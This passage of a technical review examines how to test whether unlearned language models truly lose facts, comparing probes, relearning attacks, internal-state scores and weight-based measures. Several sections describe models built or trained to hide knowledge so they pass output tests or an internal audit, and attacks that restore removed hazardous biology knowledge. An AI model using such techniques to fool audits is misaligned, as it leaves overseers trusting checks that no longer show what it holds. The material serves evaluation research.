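Lee, Kim and Jo repeated the exercise with 20 metrics when they introduced their patching score. They object that the formulas penalise only rises. If rounding makes a model less fluent, its ROUGE score falls for reasons unrelated to knowledge, and ROUGE still gets full marks for robustness. They write $\Delta$ for the change in a metric during relearning and use

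$$R=1-\frac{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}-\Delta_{\text{ref}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unl}}|+|\Delta_{\text{ref}}|}.$$

With this formula, the truth ratio scored 0.23 on relearning and ROUGE scored 0.20. Both scores are lower than before, even though the formula is more lenient towards fast relearning (the example above would score 0.67 instead of 0.5). Much of the change may be due to the different collection of unlearned models, which had 150 models instead of about 400, and a metric's robustness score may not carry over from one collection to another. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same two criteria to models that process images as well as text.

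None of the 60 models in the faithfulness test had learned the facts and then stopped expressing them.

### A model that certainly hides its facts

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) supplies this missing case with 156 invented people, each given a birth city from a list of 12. Models learn the cities of 108 people and must then forget those of 48. The remaining 48 people are controls, whom no model learns about. Every city name is a single token, so a question, a probe and the logit lens all measure the same thing. Random guessing is right 8.3% of the time.

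Kaleem built three kinds of model from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and again from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28:

- The present model learned the cities of all 108 people and never went through unlearning.
- The absent model is a never-taught reference, trained without the 48 people to be forgotten.
- The suppressed model is the present model after NPO with its lower layers frozen, so that only the top layers could change.

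One suppressed version of GPT-2 had 11 of its 12 layers frozen, so for any prompt, the hidden states leaving those layers are exactly the same as in the present model. Using the logit lens, Kaleem found the city below the layers that changed. Freezing alone doesn't prove that those hidden states contain the city, since the model might have stored it in the last layer.

To compare models with similar forgetting and damage, Kaleem kept the earliest copy of each unlearned model that met three conditions. The copy had to answer at most 15% of the forgotten questions correctly and keep at least 80% of the present model's accuracy on retained people. Its perplexity on ordinary sentences, a measure of how badly it predicts them, had to be at most 1.2 times the present model's.

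Every test gives one score for each of the 48 forgotten people. Kaleem compares a model $M$ with the never-taught reference using

$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_M>s_{\text{ref}})+\tfrac12\,P(s_M=s_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $s_M$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are the scores of randomly chosen people in the two models. If three people score 5, 3 and 1 in one model and 4, 2 and 0 in the other, the first model has the higher score in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. A value of 0.5 means that the test can't distinguish the models. A value near 0 means that nearly everyone scores lower in $M$ than in the reference.

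The table shows how well each test separated the suppressed models from the reference. To measure the relearning gain, Kaleem trained a model on half of the forgotten people, as in RTT, and measured how much its accuracy rose on the other half. Kaleem then compared this gain with that of the same model trained on people it had never learned about.

| Test | AUROC, both models |
|---|---|
| Questions in the training wording | 0.52–0.55 |
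| Reworded questions | 0.51–0.58 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.81–0.89 |
| Logit lens, highest reading in the middle layers | 0.88–1.00 |
| Relearning gain | 0.65–0.80 |

Two more reference models, trained with different random seeds, scored between 0.44 and 0.56 against the first on questions, probes and the logit lens. The suppressed models' scores on the probes and the logit lens are therefore well outside the variation between retrainings. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one reference model, so it is unknown how much that test's scores vary between retrainings.

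Kaleem had selected the suppressed models for their low accuracy on questions in the training wording, so the result for those questions was almost inevitable. The reworded questions are a fairer test, and they did no better. The design also favours tests that read hidden states, because the facts remain unchanged in layers those tests can read. Kaleem acknowledges that an unlearning method could hide facts in other ways.

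A model known to hold the facts can also expose faults in the measurement. In an earlier, unpublished version of the study, the present GPT-2 seemed to know only 38% of the facts to be forgotten and 33% of the others. The code had added padding before shorter prompts, which shifted the positions GPT-2 used for the words. With the positions corrected, the same model got everything right. A tester with only unlearned models could easily have mistaken this fault for forgetting.

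### Where the tests disagree

Kaleem then applied the tests to ordinary unlearned models, in which any layer could hide or lose the facts. Few of these models met the three conditions, and none unlearned with gradient difference did. With GPT-2, two of three NPO runs qualified, while RMU barely reduced accuracy on the people to be forgotten. With Qwen3, RMU narrowly qualified after a longer run, and Kaleem had to raise the perplexity limit to 1.35 to include all three NPO runs.

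| Model | Linear probes | Logit lens | Relearning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, RMU | 0.50–0.54 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3, NPO (three runs) | 0.54–0.62 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-2, NPO (two runs) | 0.52–0.61 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.69 |

Kaleem concludes that the probes and the relearning test give opposite results. The probes indicate that the facts are gone, because they detect about as much in these models as in one that never learned the facts, but the relearning test indicates that the facts are still present. Kaleem suggests that the weights may remain close to their old values even when the hidden states no longer carry a signal that a linear probe can detect.

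For RMU, the evidence is strong. The probes performed at chance, while relearning distinguished the RMU model from the reference about as clearly as it distinguished the suppressed models. The logit lens also found a partial trace, so even the tests of hidden states gave conflicting results.

For NPO, the disagreement is less clear than Kaleem's conclusion suggests. With 48 people per model, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.06 when two models are equivalent, so values up to about 0.62 could be due to chance. All three relearning results for NPO on Qwen3 are below that, and they overlap with the probe results.

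Kaleem's case for NPO rests more on a second scale, which uses the average score $\bar d$ on each test:

$$\text{position}=\frac{\bar d(M)-\bar d(\text{absent})}{\bar d(\text{present})-\bar d(\text{absent})}.$$

The scale places the absent model at 0 and the present model at 1. NPO on Qwen3 was between 0.01 and 0.11 for probes three quarters of the way up the network, but between 0.70 and 0.84 for relearning. The present model already knows the answers and has little left to gain from relearning, which can make the denominator small and the position unstable, as Kaleem mentions. RMU's position was 3.2, far above the intended maximum of 1.

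All five NPO runs leaned towards leftover knowledge, and one GPT-2 run, at 0.69, is hard to attribute to chance. But the runs aren't independent, because they share the same people and, within each architecture, a single reference. The models are also tiny by current standards, at 124 million and 596 million parameters, and the facts are 48 invented birth cities. A larger model might store or lose facts from pretraining differently.

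### Answers that have become too unlikely

Kaleem also compared the log-probability of the correct city, which requires only the model's output probabilities. In every unlearned model, the forgotten answers were much less likely than in the never-taught reference, with an AUROC between 0.10 and 0.17, which Kaleem calls over-suppression.

The table shows the change in log-probability from the reference in nats (natural-log units). A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7. The first column covers the control people, so it measures general damage. The second shows how much further the log-probability of answers about forgotten people fell.

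| Model | Control people | Further fall for forgotten people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, NPO (first run) | −15.9 | −7.8 | −23.7 |
| Qwen3, suppressed (27 layers frozen) | −20.6 | −38.8 | −59.4 |
| Qwen3, NPO (first run) | −11.4 | −26.2 | −37.6 |
| Qwen3, RMU | −1.2 | −6.7 | −7.8 |

Two thirds of the fall in the GPT-2 model came from damage that also caused a fall for the controls, people the model had never learned about. A damaged model could therefore fail this test without any unlearning, unless the tester subtracts the change for the controls. When Kaleem subtracted it, a clear fall remained in every unlearned model.

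The test also depends on using models that were never taught the city as the reference. Those models gave the city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats on GPT-2 and −11.4 on Qwen3, presumably because they confidently named some other city. An even spread over the 12 options would give each one −2.5 nats, so with that as the reference, even the never-taught models would look over-suppressed.

Dorna and colleagues saw a related effect on TOFU. They combined several metrics into a forgetting score, which was 0 before unlearning and 0.31 for a model never taught the data. Unlearning with gradient difference raised the score to 0.97, far above that of the never-taught model. In membership-inference tests, the unlearned model also looked very different from one that had never seen the data.

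Over-suppression is a sign of unlearning, but it doesn't show whether the fact survives. If the true city has fallen below the other 11, it can still be recovered, as in the earlier example of a model that always picks the wrong founding year. If all 12 cities have become equally unlikely for the forgotten people, the probabilities can be used to identify those people but not their birthplaces. Checking how often the true city ranks last would distinguish the two cases.

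Kaleem recommends the test because it takes little compute and flagged every unlearned model. However, the study has no unlearned model that is known to have lost its facts completely, and the test might flag such a model too.

### A rule that failed on known cases

Kaleem's earlier version also used a rule based on drift, the distance that hidden states move during unlearning. The rule counted a change as specific to the forgotten facts if the hidden states for forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. To check the rule on a case where information was known to have been removed, Kaleem used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which removes the information about a property that linear probes can detect.

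Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that hidden states don't help a linear classifier predict a label, such as the birth city, if and only if their average is the same for every label. If the averages are equal, the classifier's average prediction is also the same for every label, because it depends only on the average hidden state. For a convex loss, giving everyone with the same label their average prediction never increases their average loss. The classifier therefore can't beat one that ignores the hidden states.

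LEACE changes each hidden state $h$ to

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu).$$

$\mu$ is the average hidden state. The matrix $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With 12 cities, subtracting the result removes at most 11 directions. LEACE changes the hidden states less than any other linear edit of this kind that equalises the averages.

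The drift rule rejected LEACE at every layer of GPT-2, where the ratios ranged from 1.08 to 1.40. It would also have rejected the GPT-2 that was never taught the facts, whose ratios ranged from 1.02 to 1.26. On Qwen3, the rule accepted the last layer of a suppressed model, with a ratio of 1.60, although the 27 layers below still held the facts. Like CKA, the ratio measures how much the hidden states have changed and doesn't show which facts they still carry.

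LEACE removes information less completely than Kaleem's comparison implies. Its guarantee covers linear classifiers with convex losses, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative when judged by AUROC. For example, suppose the hidden states for four people born in Paris have values of 1, 1, 1 and −3 along one direction, and those for four people born in Rome are all 0. Both averages are 0, but the person born in Paris scores higher in three quarters of the Paris–Rome pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75.

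Kaleem's own check contains a hint of such a trace. After LEACE, probes predicted the city with 0% accuracy, when guessing would give 8%. A never-taught model doesn't have this pattern. It probably arose because LEACE had used everyone's true city to equalise the averages. If the Parisians in a probe's training data lay slightly to one side of the common average, those left for testing had to lie on the other side, so the probe was consistently wrong.

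Erasing information at one layer also doesn't guarantee that it is erased at the next. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, used a related edit to remove a forgotten category from one layer of an image classifier. A linear probe could explain only 1.4% of the variation between forgotten and retained pictures at that layer, but 46% one layer later. The next layer is nonlinear, so it can turn traces that a linear probe misses into ones that the probe can detect.

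### Putting the reference through the test

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) asked whether a reference model that was never taught the facts to be forgotten would pass the tests for unlearned models. They used nine open models from five families, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and five random seeds for each model, which gave 45 combinations, or cells. In each cell, a model learned eight invented facts, mixed with ordinary Wikipedia text, and then had to forget four of them. The reference had the same training without those four. In total, they produced 820 unlearned models.

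A common test compares such a model's predictions with the reference model's on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that many models passed this test while still knowing the facts. On new wordings, the models that passed had a loss 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned the facts, which makes the right answer about 17 times as likely. Methods such as NPO and gradient ascent had often suppressed only the wordings in their training data.

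Yang and Yeung therefore designed a screen that uses new wordings. For each forgotten fact, it takes the unlearned model's loss and subtracts the loss of the base model, which had not yet learned any of the invented facts. It does the same for control facts that no model ever learned. If the differences are significantly lower for the forgotten facts than for the controls, the screen rejects the unlearned model because it retains too much knowledge of the forgotten facts.

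The number of control facts decides whether this can work at all. Four forgotten facts and four controls can be arranged in only

$$\binom{8}{4}=70$$

ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. With up to 20 unlearned models per cell, the correction for multiple tests requires a p-value of 0.0025. The screen could therefore never reject anything, however much the models remembered. With 16 controls there are 4,845 arrangements, and the screen rejected 498 of the 820 models. In a separate check with wordings kept back until the end, it rejected the original taught model in all 45 cells and accepted the reference in 44.

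Other requirements failed this kind of check badly. One was a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts. Another was that the model, after being taught the forgotten facts again, end up within 0.5 nats of the original taught model on other text. The reference met the first requirement in 11 cells and the second in 7, and passed everything, including the screen, in only one. Even the original taught model, which had learned the retained facts, failed the first requirement in 41 cells. Only three of the 820 unlearned models passed everything, which reflects the thresholds more than the unlearning methods.

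Yang and Yeung then set the thresholds from the reference's results, with a tolerance based on how much independently retrained references differed. With these thresholds, 38 models in 15 cells passed, but 29 of them were from the Qwen family, which had the loosest tolerance because its references varied most. When they applied the strictest tolerance to every family, only four models passed.

The screen also needs facts that a model can't guess without being taught them. On TOFU, it rejected every unlearned model, because a reference model that was never taught the facts had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten questions and about 8 on the new control questions. This gap fits Feng and colleagues' conclusion that training on the retained authors helps a model guess about the forgotten ones. It also means that no realistic amount of forgetting would have been enough to pass the screen.

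### Two low values with opposite meanings

Kaleem calls the over-suppression result "the same phenomenon" as Yang and Yeung's 2.82 nats. Both papers describe a value below the never-taught level, but the values measure opposite things.

| Study | What is lower than in a never-taught model | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Yeung | The loss on forgotten facts, by 2.82 nats on average | The right answer is too likely, so the model still knows something |
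| Kaleem | The log-probability of forgotten answers, by 8 to 61 nats | The right answer is too unlikely, so the model is over-suppressed |

Yang and Yeung's figure doesn't confirm Kaleem's, because a lower loss means a higher probability. Their comparison of methods does confirm it, since gradient ascent and NPO often raised the loss on forgotten facts far above the reference's, which is over-suppression in Kaleem's sense.

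Both errors could occur in one model. NPO might make an answer far too unlikely in the wording it trained on and leave it too likely in others. An average over the wordings could then fall close to the reference's value and make the model look as if it had never learned the fact. A tester needs to check for answers that are too unlikely as well as too likely, and to report results for the training wording separately from those for other wordings.

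### Models built to pass

Yang and Yeung also built models that hide facts on purpose. For the simplest, they subtracted 10 from the original taught model's logits for the forgotten answers. This divides the odds of each answer token by about 22,000 but leaves all the knowledge in the weights.

The screen accepted this model in 28 of the 45 cells because it rejects only models that know too much. Requiring the loss to be close to the reference's caught most of the rest. In 12 cells, mostly involving Qwen or OLMo models, the model still passed every output-based test because the subtraction happened to bring its loss within the tolerance. Adjusting the size of the subtraction for each model would probably have produced more passes. Kaleem's log-probability test would also have trouble with such models, because it checks for the same kind of mismatch with the reference.

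Yang and Yeung expect that retraining would expose the trick at once, but they didn't test this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues provide some evidence that it would. They studied image classifiers with a backdoor, which makes the network give an answer chosen by an attacker when a picture contains a hidden pattern. An edit to the last layer made the backdoor look mostly inactive, but probes still found it in the layer below. After a single training step on 120 clean pictures and 8 with the pattern, the backdoor worked 76% to 100% of the time, depending on its type. In a network that had never had the backdoor, the same step left the rate at 1% to 2%.

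They also prove that no test of outputs can rule out hidden knowledge. Any model with the desired outputs, such as a reference model that was never taught the knowledge, can be given extra hidden units that compute everything the original taught model computed. If these units are connected to the output with weights of zero, they don't change the model's output for any input, yet a probe can read from the new model whatever it could read from the taught model.

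Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend probing every layer and comparing the scores with the range found in several retrained models. A score above that range suggests hidden knowledge, and a score below it suggests over-unlearning. They tested this on small image classifiers made to forget the handwritten digit 3. Nearly all of the 14 unlearning methods cut accuracy on that digit to 0.6% or less, including one that deleted the output for "3" and left every hidden layer unchanged. None of the approximate methods scored within the range on every probe.

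## Which measurements predict recovery

In Kaleem's experiments, linear probes and retraining gave conflicting results for the same unlearned model. One way to decide which to trust is to test how well each measurement predicts the amount of knowledge that comes back after an attack on the model.

A test could be good at detecting whether a model still holds a fact but bad at predicting how much an attack will recover. For example, it may detect a real trace of a fact that is too faint for a short attack to restore. Detection requires only that the test distinguish a model that holds the fact from one that doesn't. Prediction is a matter of degree, so checking it requires many unlearned models. The test predicts well if the models with worse scores before an attack also recover more of the lost knowledge during it.

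Most of the studies below use Spearman's rank correlation. The tester ranks $n$ models by the measurement and again by recovery, takes the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks, and (if there are no ties) computes

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the two orders agree, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means there is no relation. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a score and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on recovery, $\rho$ is 0.8.

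A model that never forgot anything has nothing to recover, and a badly broken model may recover nothing because it can no longer answer questions. A measurement that only identifies these models can therefore seem to predict how long forgetting lasts.

### Attacking the internals to forecast prompts

An attack on a model's internals might indicate how well the model would hold up against prompts nobody has tried. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. They saved eight copies during training with each of eight unlearning methods and added one public model.

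They ran 11 attacks on every model and measured how much each raised accuracy on the WMDP questions. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and each used the same text for all questions, so the text could not supply the individual answers. The other six tampered with the model. One perturbed the vectors that represent the input tokens, one perturbed the hidden states at a layer, one set the least important weights to zero (pruning), and one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. The last two fine-tuned it on biology papers, one by changing all the weights and the other by training small added matrices.

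The rises under the first four kinds of tampering tended to go together with the rises under prompt attacks. This could happen trivially, because a copy saved early in unlearning has forgotten little and can't rise much under any attack. Che and colleagues reduce the problem by weighting each model by an unlearning score,

$$S=\frac{[W(M)-W(M')]-[U(M)-U(M')]}{W(M)-0.25},$$

where $W$ is accuracy on WMDP, $U$ is a measure of general ability, $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the unlearned one. A model that scores at chance on WMDP and has lost no general ability gets 1, while one that has forgotten nothing, or has forgotten everything alike, gets a value near 0 and hardly counts.

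Fine-tuning on biology papers was useful in a different way. The table shows accuracy for the best copy from some of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

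On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. A developer who assumed that some future prompt would recover as much as fine-tuning did would therefore have been too optimistic about only one model. These results show that fine-tuning underestimates a model's robustness, which makes it useful as a safety margin. The paper's introduction mistakenly says the opposite, that fine-tuning can "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness".

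No theorem guarantees the margin by which tampering attacks beat prompts. Someone with the weights could leave them unchanged and use a prompt, so the best possible tampering attack is at least as strong as the best prompt, but a particular fine-tuning run may be weaker. On the original Llama, the best prompt attack tested reached 75% and the best tampering attack reached 71%. The margin can also be wide. After representation rerouting, fine-tuning brought accuracy to 66% and prompts brought it to 28%, so the fine-tuning result is a poor estimate of how much a prompt would recover.

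A stricter check used an attack by the UK AI Security Institute, which kept the method secret from the co-authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations were weaker than before, though pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia still tracked the attack's success. Correlations with scores on the institute's biology test were weaker still. Tampering tests may therefore predict the success of new attacks better than they predict performance on new tasks.

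In Che and colleagues' experiments, tampering attacks added little predictive value for a tester who already had some prompt attacks. The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97. Che and colleagues fitted regressions to predict the strongest prompt attack's success on models from an unlearning method that the regression had not seen. With four attacks as predictors, allowing some of them to be tampering attacks raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack. Che and colleagues also found no clear correlation in a parallel experiment on jailbreaks, which had only nine models.

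Retraining and prompting don't always rank unlearning methods the same way. Rybak and colleagues compared an NPO model and a SimNPO model whose output scores and relearning curves looked similar. Their automated prompts succeeded on 60% of questions against the NPO model and 33% against the SimNPO model.

### How close the knowledge is to the output

Tampering tests use one attack to predict the result of another, and a measurement that didn't require attacking the model would take less compute. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) reason that retraining reconnects stored knowledge to the model's output, so knowledge already close to the output should return sooner. They look for such knowledge in the middle and later layers with a test called J-Access.

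The logit lens can misread those layers if unlearning has rotated the hidden states, so Song and colleagues use the Jacobian lens instead, a tool that other researchers introduced in 2026 for reading ordinary models. It first estimates, over generic text, how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ alters the hidden states at a later layer $T$:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

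It then carries the hidden state forward with this matrix before applying the output layer $W$:

$$z_\ell = W\,\operatorname{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix is an average over many texts, so it only approximates what the later layers would do with a particular hidden state.

For the main score, the tester asks questions that point to a forgotten TOFU author without giving the name. A question counts as a hit if any part of the name is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at any of the chosen layers and positions. The tester keeps only the questions for which the model doesn't produce the name in its answer. With $A$ for the share of hits, the score is

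$$\text{J-Access}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{reference}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{reference}}}.$$

Suppose the lens finds the name in 60% of questions for the original model, 20% for the never-taught reference and 48% for the unlearned model. The score is then 28/40, or 0.7.

Song and colleagues applied this to 398 unlearned models that the OpenUnlearning project had published. The median score was 0.69. In 85% of the models the lens found more hits than in the reference, and in 73% the excess was significant after correction for the number of tests. Models trained to say "I don't know" had a median of 1.00, RMU models 0.88 and NPO models 0.00. Because the main score is based on names, a high value shows that the model still connects the question with the right author, but not that it still holds a particular fact about that author.

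Several checks suggest that the score isn't an artefact of the lens. The signal disappeared when the researchers replaced the authors with invented counterparts that no model had seen, and it remained when they refitted the lens to the unlearned models. The score also agreed fairly well with the Unlearning Depth Score, which uses patching ($\rho=-0.72$, negative because a greater depth means more erasure).

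For the forecast, Song and colleagues fine-tuned a selection of these models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on questions about the rest, as in RTT. They gave the reference model the same training. A fact counted as revived if the model's ROUGE score on it was below half the original model's score before this training and at least half afterward. Excess revival is the model's revival rate minus the reference model's.

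| What J-Access forecasts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Excess revival, all attacked models | +0.35 |
| The same, controlling for forget quality and model utility | +0.33 |
| Excess revival within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| The same, with a score that also looks for words from the answers | +0.71 |
| Training steps until recovery | −0.70 |
| Excess revival among models with forget quality above 0.01 | +0.18 |

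After controlling for forget quality and model utility, the partial correlation between J-Access and recovery is +0.33. This is almost as high as the plain correlation, so J-Access adds information beyond those two output scores. The calculation leaves out answer probability and extraction strength, so it doesn't show that J-Access predicts recovery better than output tests in general.

The −0.70 for training steps has no such control, though it looks much stronger. Recovery here means that the average probability of the right answers reaches half of its original level. A model that already gives the right answers a fairly high probability starts closer to that level, and an output test would have shown this too.

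The last row matters most to a developer, who would release only a model that had passed the usual tests. Among such models, the correlation was +0.18. The weak correlation is partly expected, because models that have passed the same test differ less from each other. But J-Access predicts recovery least well for the models where a forecast would be most useful.

J-Access also did not predict which facts would return. Song and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each measurement separated the facts that later revived from those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. The version of J-Access they had committed to in advance scored 0.504. A more favourable version scored 0.555, about the same as the logit lens at 0.548, and the plain probability of the answer before the attack scored 0.582. Adding J-Access to the output measurements improved the forecast by 0.0002.

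These results suggest that unlearning disables a pathway that many facts share, and that retraining on a few authors restores it for the rest. If so, the state of the pathway would affect how much knowledge returns in total, and the details of the retraining would determine which facts return. RTT relies on the same assumption, which is plausible but not demonstrated in either case.

### Training a model to pass the audit

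If a low J-Access score goes with less recovery, a developer might train the model to lower the score. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty for names that could be read with the Jacobian lens. They used three random seeds for each penalty strength. The table compares the results with models not trained against the audit, including versions of gradient difference and RMU rated as deep or shallow on the Unlearning Depth Score.

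| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Medium penalty | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Strong penalty | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, deep | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| RMU, shallow | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |

The penalty lowered the audit score, and retraining recovered more facts. Patching showed no deeper erasure, so the training had made the names harder to read with the lens without removing what retraining relies on. Model utility fell from 0.53 to 0.47, but general damage probably doesn't explain the extra recovery, because damage usually slows relearning.

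Patil and colleagues had seen a milder case of this when rephrased questions still drew answers from a model they had edited to flatten its logit-lens readings. Song and colleagues' result is worse for the developer because the score improved while the risk grew. They conclude that testers should keep such audits separate from training unless other evidence confirms that optimising them removes the knowledge. The experiment covers one audit, one kind of penalty and one benchmark, so it doesn't show that every internal score would fail this way. For instance, nobody has repeated it by training a model against the Unlearning Depth Score.

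The table also shows that J-Access predicts recovery poorly across different methods. Models with scores between 0.55 and 0.67 recovered from 28% to 80% of the facts. The Unlearning Depth Score ranked the models more accurately, but the researchers had used it to choose the deep and shallow versions.

### Which weights changed

Changes in the weights can also predict recovery. Siddiqui and colleagues found that image classifiers resisted recovery better when unlearning moved the weights further. *Distance Is Not Enough* replaces that distance with the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), which depends on which weights moved.

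During fine-tuning, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the weight's input, so training on a text can't change a weight whose input stays at zero throughout that text. An edit to weights that receive nonzero input mainly on the forgotten material should therefore survive retraining on other material.

Let $W_{ij}$ be a weight in the original model that multiplies input $j$. The tester measures the average size of that input on forget-set text, $x^f_j$, and on retained text, $x^r_j$. The weight's importance to each is

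$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j}.$$

With $D$ for the squared change that unlearning made to every weight,

$$\text{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers match in proportion. For example, suppose a model has two weights of size 1. The first has an input of 3 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, and the second has the reverse. If unlearning changes only the first weight, FRAG is about 0.88. If it changes both weights equally, FRAG is 0, however large the change.

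FRAG addresses an obvious weakness of weight distance, which is that weights can move far without the model forgetting much. In one test, random noise moved the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model almost as far as the paper's own unlearning method did. The noise lowered the model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so there was almost nothing for retraining to recover. Retraining didn't raise the score, which could be mistaken for robustness. FRAG rated the noisy model far below the unlearned one.

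The main comparison used 30 models that had unlearned parts of TOFU, covering five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of Llama. Three of the methods (gradient difference, NPO and RMU) make small changes to many weights. The other two, selective pruning and the paper's own method, FRP, set a small share of the weights to zero. The researchers retrained each model on forgotten and retained data together and measured the rise in extraction strength. A high FRAG is meant to indicate robustness, so a good predictor should correlate strongly and negatively with this rise. The correlation was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for weight distance. Without the FRP models, which FRAG might favour by design, the figures were −0.74 and −0.10.

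The paper's data on individual models doesn't support those figures. The paper lists the distance, FRAG and the rise in extraction strength for each model, so anyone can recalculate the correlations.

| Models | Distance, as reported | FRAG, as reported | FRAG, from the listed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller Llama, all 15 | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.66 |
| Smaller Llama, without FRP | −0.36 | −0.85 | −0.33 |
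| Larger Llama, without FRP | +0.13 | −0.71 | −0.31 |

The same list reproduces all three correlations for distance exactly, so the models and the attack match. Rounding can't explain the gap for FRAG, because even if every tie in the listed scores were broken in the way that most strengthens the correlation, the last column would reach only −0.70, −0.42 and −0.36. Either the reported correlations or the listed scores must be wrong, or they come from different versions of the measure. Until someone resolves this, −0.78 is best treated as an upper estimate of the correlation's strength.

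The paper acknowledges that FRAG ranks dense methods, which change most weights a little, only coarsely. Among the gradient difference, NPO and RMU models, the correlations calculated from the listed values are +0.33 for the smaller Llama and −0.13 for the larger one. With nine models each, neither differs clearly from zero. FRAG therefore mainly separates pruning from the methods that most developers use, and those developers can't use it to predict which of their models will resist recovery.

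FRAG's practical advantage is speed. Computing it for the smaller Llama took 25 seconds, while even the shortest retraining attack took about half an hour. The researchers also tried to apply another of Siddiqui and colleagues' measures, the rise in loss on the path between the original weights and the unlearned ones. Loss rose only for the models from selective pruning, so the measure could not rank the others.

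### Telling resistance from collapse

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measure how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to different kinds of text. For a body of text $C$, they estimate how strongly each weight $\theta_i$ affects the loss $L$:

$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

Statisticians call this the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information. The Concept Fisher (CoFi) shift is the relative change in the whole list of values between the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

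$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C)=\frac{\lVert F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times100\%.$$

The tester computes the shift for forget-set text, harmless text on neighbouring subjects, and general text from Wikipedia. A large shift shows that the model now responds differently to that text. Unlearning may have removed the knowledge, suppressed it, or damaged the model.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 11 methods to Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP and then briefly fine-tuned each model on forget-set text. The table gives accuracy lost and regained in percentage points, averaged over the biology and cybersecurity questions. General accuracy is the score on unrelated exam subjects before the fine-tuning. The original model scored 65.7% on those subjects.

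| Method | CoFi shift, forget set | CoFi shift, general text | General accuracy | Accuracy lost | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.2% | 65.7% | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| ATU | 0.03% | 0.2% | 65.7% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Obliviate | 0.08% | 0.9% | 65.9% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| DPO | 7.60% | 0.2% | 64.1% | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| NPO | 6.06% | 1.9% | 62.9% | 16.8 | 15.9 |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 2.2% | 60.8% | 18.3 | 17.3 |
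| RMU | 7.05% | 0.2% | 64.7% | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 0.5% | 61.4% | 30.8 | 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 15.3% | 26.8% | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 2.81% | 11.4% | 24.0% | 31.4 | 0.2 |
| LoKU+FILA | 14.21% | 12.2% | 25.3% | 33.6 | 1.2 |

Among the five models that had forgotten something and still worked, the CoFi shift on the forget set had a correlation of −0.3 with the accuracy regained. DPO had the largest shift of the five and regained the least. Across all the models, the correlation was 0.65, meaning that a bigger internal change went with more recovery. This seems to contradict Siddiqui and colleagues, but three of the methods had changed almost nothing, so those models had nothing to regain.

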